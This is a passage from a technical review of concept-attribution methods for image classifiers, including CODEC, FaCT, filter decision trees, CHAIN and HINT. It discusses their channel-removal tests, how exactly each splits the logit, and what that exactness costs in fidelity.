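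The method is practical for a network of this size. Computing contributions for all 50,000 images and 16 layers took about 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, and training an autoencoder took three to seven minutes per layer.

### How far do the tests justify calling it causal?

Melander and colleagues describe a contribution as a direct causal measure. A gradient describes the causal effect of only a tiny change to one activation. Integrated Gradients adds up these effects along its path without removing the channel. Stronger support for calling the measure causal comes from experiments in which the researchers changed the network.

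Each experiment used the mode that best matched a class and either removed its highest-weighted channels or kept only those. For "black widow", a spider, the experiment used the two best-matching modes. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across ImageNet classes, destroying the network's accuracy on a class took fewer removals when the channels were chosen by contribution modes than by activation modes. Removals were much more effective from the seventh block of ResNet-50 onwards.

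They also combined all the modes related to dogs. Removing these modes' channels from late layers left the network unable to classify dogs but had little effect on how it classified other images. This is evidence that the method can find channels for a broad category as well as for a single class.

The results for keeping channels are harder to interpret. With only the selected channels left, the network still classified black widows correctly and failed on other classes. But a network that labeled every image "black widow" would get the same result. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the reduced network gave that label to images of other classes.

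The choice of comparison class matters for the removals too. The broad tests used a random other class, which usually looks nothing like the target. A different kind of spider would be a harder test of whether the channels are specific to black widows. Removing a channel also removes its response to every feature it detects. If the channel for birds and wheels belonged to a bird mode, removing it could make the network worse at recognizing cars, and a test on a randomly chosen class would rarely show this.

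The experiments also don't show that a mode works as a unit. Channels belong to the same mode because they tend to contribute to the same images, but they could do this while acting independently. Removing them separately and together and comparing the effects would test this. It would also be useful to compare modes with a simpler method that averages each channel's contributions over all images of a class and picks the channels with the largest averages. The best "panda" mode had a correlation of 0.6 with that average, so the two methods would choose somewhat different channels. The experiments compare contribution modes with activation modes, and the results support using contributions but don't show how much the autoencoder adds.

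Some of the best evidence for contributions comes from a vision transformer, ViT-B, even though the removals worked less well there than in ResNet-50. A transformer divides an image into patches and has no convolutional channels, so Melander and colleagues treated its hidden dimensions as channels and its patches as positions. In two of the three kinds of layer they examined, activation modes matched the classes better than contribution modes did. But removing the contribution modes did more selective damage. In the deeper half of the network, removing activation modes from the main stream of features even hurt other classes more than the target class. A group of units can therefore indicate a class very well without producing the decision.

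One likely reason for the weaker results, according to the researchers, is that adding up patches may not suit how a transformer organises its calculations. Another is that information can bypass many of its layers. Removing an entire attention or fully connected layer from one block reduced performance by only about 10%, so removing part of such a layer could not have much effect. The researchers also acknowledge that some of their ResNet-50 analyses cover only certain blocks. For language models, they have so far measured only how long the contributions take to compute.

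### An exact split by design

CODEC explains an existing network approximately. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, instead build a network whose logits split exactly into learned concepts. They start from a B-cos network, in which each unit computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

Here x is the unit's input and w is its weight vector, scaled to length one. The cosine is 1 when x and w point in the same direction and shrinks towards 0 as they diverge, so the unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights. The unit has no bias term, and for a given image the cosine factor is a fixed number, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The same is true of a stack of such layers.

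At a chosen layer, a sparse autoencoder turns the activations at each position into concept activations. In the CNN versions there are 8,192 or 16,384 possible concepts, and the autoencoder keeps only the 16 or 32 largest at each position. It then rebuilds the layer's activations from those concepts, and the later layers receive only the rebuilt version. The autoencoder has no biases either. Write Uk(x, y) for the activation of concept k at position (x, y), and Wk(x, y) for its effective weight on the logit. Then

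logit = Σk Σ(x, y) Wk(x, y) · Uk(x, y)

The inner sum is the contribution of concept k. In one example, the concept "yellow" contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". The equation is exact because every signal that reaches the logit passes through the concepts and no bias term is left unattributed.

The same equation links concepts in different layers. With one autoencoder at an early layer and another at a later one, it can split the activation of a late concept, instead of the logit, into contributions from the early concepts. For example, a "curve" concept contributes 2.9% of the activation of a "wheel" concept. Such a link is an exact counterpart of the link scores in a decomposition tree, and it covers the late concept's whole map rather than just its peak.

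Multiplying these percentages along a path can give the wrong result. The activation of "wheel" counts every position equally, but the logit may depend more on one wheel than on another. If the curve helped to detect only the less important wheel, its share of the logit would be smaller than the product. To get the right figure, one has to weight each position by its effect on the logit before splitting the late concept.

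An exact split also doesn't necessarily show how the output would change if an input were removed. For example, a single unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4) has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 3/5, so its output is 1.8. The exact split gives 1.8 to the first input and 0 to the second, because the second input's weight is zero. But removing the second input raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, so the second input was lowering the output despite its score of 0.

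This is because the split treats the cosine factor as fixed, much as gradient × activation treats ReLU switches as fixed. Gradient × input lets the factor vary and gives 2.95 and −1.15 for the same unit. These scores also add up to 1.8, and they do show that the second input lowered the output. The architecture guarantees that its own split adds up, but not that each share predicts the effect of a removal.

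Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested this on eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes by deleting concepts in order of their contributions. The logit and the accuracy fell faster than when they ranked concepts by gradients or by Sobol indices, which estimate importance from many random deletions. The Sobol comparison is somewhat unfair, because the large number of concepts forced the researchers to use far fewer samples than usual. Even so, computing the Sobol indices took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

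In an early layer, deleting only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. The cause was a small set of concepts that were active in every image. The researchers think these represent the layer's average activations, which an ordinary autoencoder could store in its biases. This autoencoder's biases had been removed, so it may have used concepts instead. Such concepts can contribute heavily to a decision without helping to explain why one image got a different label from another. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, the sudden collapse disappeared and their ranking still did best.

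### What the exactness costs

The autoencoder in FaCT doesn't reproduce the layer perfectly, and the rest of the network uses this imperfect reconstruction. The scores are exact for this altered network, but they can't explain a decision by the original B-cos network, let alone by an ordinary ResNet-50. On ImageNet, the loss of accuracy compared with the original B-cos networks was below 3% for every architecture and layer shown. On a dataset of bird species, it was below 1%. These comparisons appear to use one autoencoder at a time, so a network with two or more, which the links between layers require, might lose more accuracy. The extra computing time is less than 0.2 milliseconds per image.

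In return, the concepts seem easier to understand than channels. In one study, 38 volunteers rated them far more interpretable than the channels of a B-cos network. Showing which pixels activated a concept helped most in early layers, where it added about half a point on a five-point scale to the ratings of concepts that had been hard to interpret. Some concepts still got low ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that a faithful explanation need not be interpretable.

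Classes also share concepts, which is useful for studying mistakes. When the network labelled one image of a basketball game "volleyball", concepts that seemed to represent a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt and limbs contributed to both the "volleyball" and "basketball" logits. One other concept contributed only to "volleyball", and another only to "basketball". A heat map for either class would not have separated the shared evidence from the evidence that distinguished the two classes.

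Training the autoencoder again could give a different list of concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared autoencoders that kept different numbers of concepts for the same layer, and got stability scores of 0.76 for an early layer and 0.70 for a late one. Each list would still split the logit exactly, as in the example with wheels and feathers. Someone using the method could train two or three autoencoders and put more trust in the concepts that recur.

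### Earlier routes from channels to concepts

Researchers tried to attach meanings to contributions well before sparse autoencoders became popular. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, changed the training so that each filter in the top convolutional layer would respond to one part of an object, such as an animal's head. They added a penalty that pushes each channel to have a single peak when its part is present and to stay inactive otherwise. The penalty needs no labelled parts, but a person has to name each filter afterwards. It isn't compatible with skip connections, so the method doesn't work on ResNet-50.

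They then scored each filter by gradient × activation and built a decision tree from the results. This tree groups images, unlike the decomposition trees described earlier. Every training image of a class starts as a leaf with its own list of gradients. The algorithm repeatedly merges groups of images for which the network uses the filters in similar ways, and gives each group a common list that leaves out unimportant filters. A new image follows the branches that best match its own gradients, producing an explanation such as "a head filter contributes 2.32%".

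The tree shows the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy unusually clearly. These results are for VGG-16 on 30 kinds of animal, where the CNN itself was 96.7% accurate. The match score is how closely the tree's filter scores agree with gradient × activation for the individual image, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Level of the tree | Average number of groups | Match with the image's own scores | Classification accuracy |
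|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 0.23 | 94.4% |
| 10th | 69.1 | 0.36 | 88.7% |
| 100th | 402.1 | 0.65 | 88.7% |
| Leaves | One per training image | 1.00 | 87.8% |

With about five groups, the tree is easy to read and classifies well, but its scores have little in common with those of the individual image. The match at the leaves is perfect by definition, because a leaf stores the image's own gradients, so it doesn't show that gradient × activation is right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tree is only an approximate explanation, because it drops minor filters and the penalty doesn't fully tie each filter to one part.

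*CHAIN* (Wang, Cui and Wang, 2020) starts with concepts that people had already labelled in a large image collection. It sorts them into colours, materials, parts, objects and scenes, and matches each level to one layer of the network, from colours at the bottom to scenes at the top. For each concept, it fits a weighted sum of the layer's channels that predicts whether a pixel belongs to the concept, so a concept can be spread over many channels.

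To connect two layers for one image, the researchers switched off different sets of channels in the lower layer and recorded how much the concept in the upper layer changed. They fitted a linear regression to the results, with a penalty on the number of channels, to get one weight per channel. They then expressed these channels as lower-level concepts and repeated the procedure further down. This can trace a scene to objects, then to parts, materials and colours.

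CHAIN's weights come from removing channels in groups, so they can reflect some effects that single removals miss. CHAIN loses information through its linear fits, which can't represent interactions between channels, and through its fixed vocabulary of concepts. If the network relies on something nobody labelled, CHAIN must describe it using other concepts or leave it out. The journal version, *Interpreting Bottom-Up Decision-Making of CNNs via Hierarchical Inference* (2021), likens the hierarchy to the way people recognise things. That resemblance is weak evidence about the network, because the researchers chose in advance which layer would represent which level.

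HINT, the method that found the channel for birds and cars, takes its concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. It marks the regions of a layer's map that matter for a concept such as "mammal" and trains a simple classifier to recognise those regions from the channels. It then estimates each channel's Shapley value for this classifier.

This revealed structure that the training labels didn't contain. In VGG-19, channel 445 of the same late layer was important for "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", although the network had learned only specific classes such as "husky". The classifier for "mammal" hardly worked in an early layer, with an F1 score of 0.04, but reached about 0.8 in the late one. (An F1 score combines missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect.)

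HINT's scores describe the added classifier rather than the network's logit. HINT supports the associations by using the classifiers to locate objects in photographs, often as accurately as methods designed for that purpose. This confirms that the channels contain information about the concepts, but doesn't show that they influenced a decision. The formula also takes absolute values, so it can't distinguish a channel that supports a concept from one that counts against it.

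### Choosing between meaning and fidelity

| Method | What it scores | Source of the meaning | Main loss of fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODEC | Groups of channels | Matching classes and image maps | Negative contributions and about 15% of the variance |
| FaCT | Learned concepts | People inspect example images | Exact only for a network rebuilt around the concepts |
| Decision tree over filters | Filters for object parts | People name each filter | A changed network, and scores shared by many images |
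| CHAIN | Labelled concepts | A labelled image collection | Linear fits and a fixed vocabulary |
| HINT | Channels, for each concept | WordNet categories | Scores a separate classifier instead of the logit |

Concept Relevance Propagation avoids most of these losses by treating each channel as a concept, but then has no answer to polysemantic channels.

FaCT and the decision tree are poor choices for explaining a network already in use, because both replace the network first. CODEC is better suited to finding which channels matter for a class, and CHAIN to questions about concepts someone has labelled. FaCT makes most sense for a new system whose designers can accept slightly lower accuracy.

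A method that describes a concept as a pattern over channels also allows a more precise removal test. In the example with wheels and feathers, the two units of wheel supply 4 and 2 of the activations 5 and 4. Subtracting them leaves 1 and 2, the activations an image with only feathers would produce, and the logit falls from 6 to 0, as the wheel's score predicts. Setting the first channel to zero instead leaves 0 and 4, which no mixture of wheels and feathers can produce.
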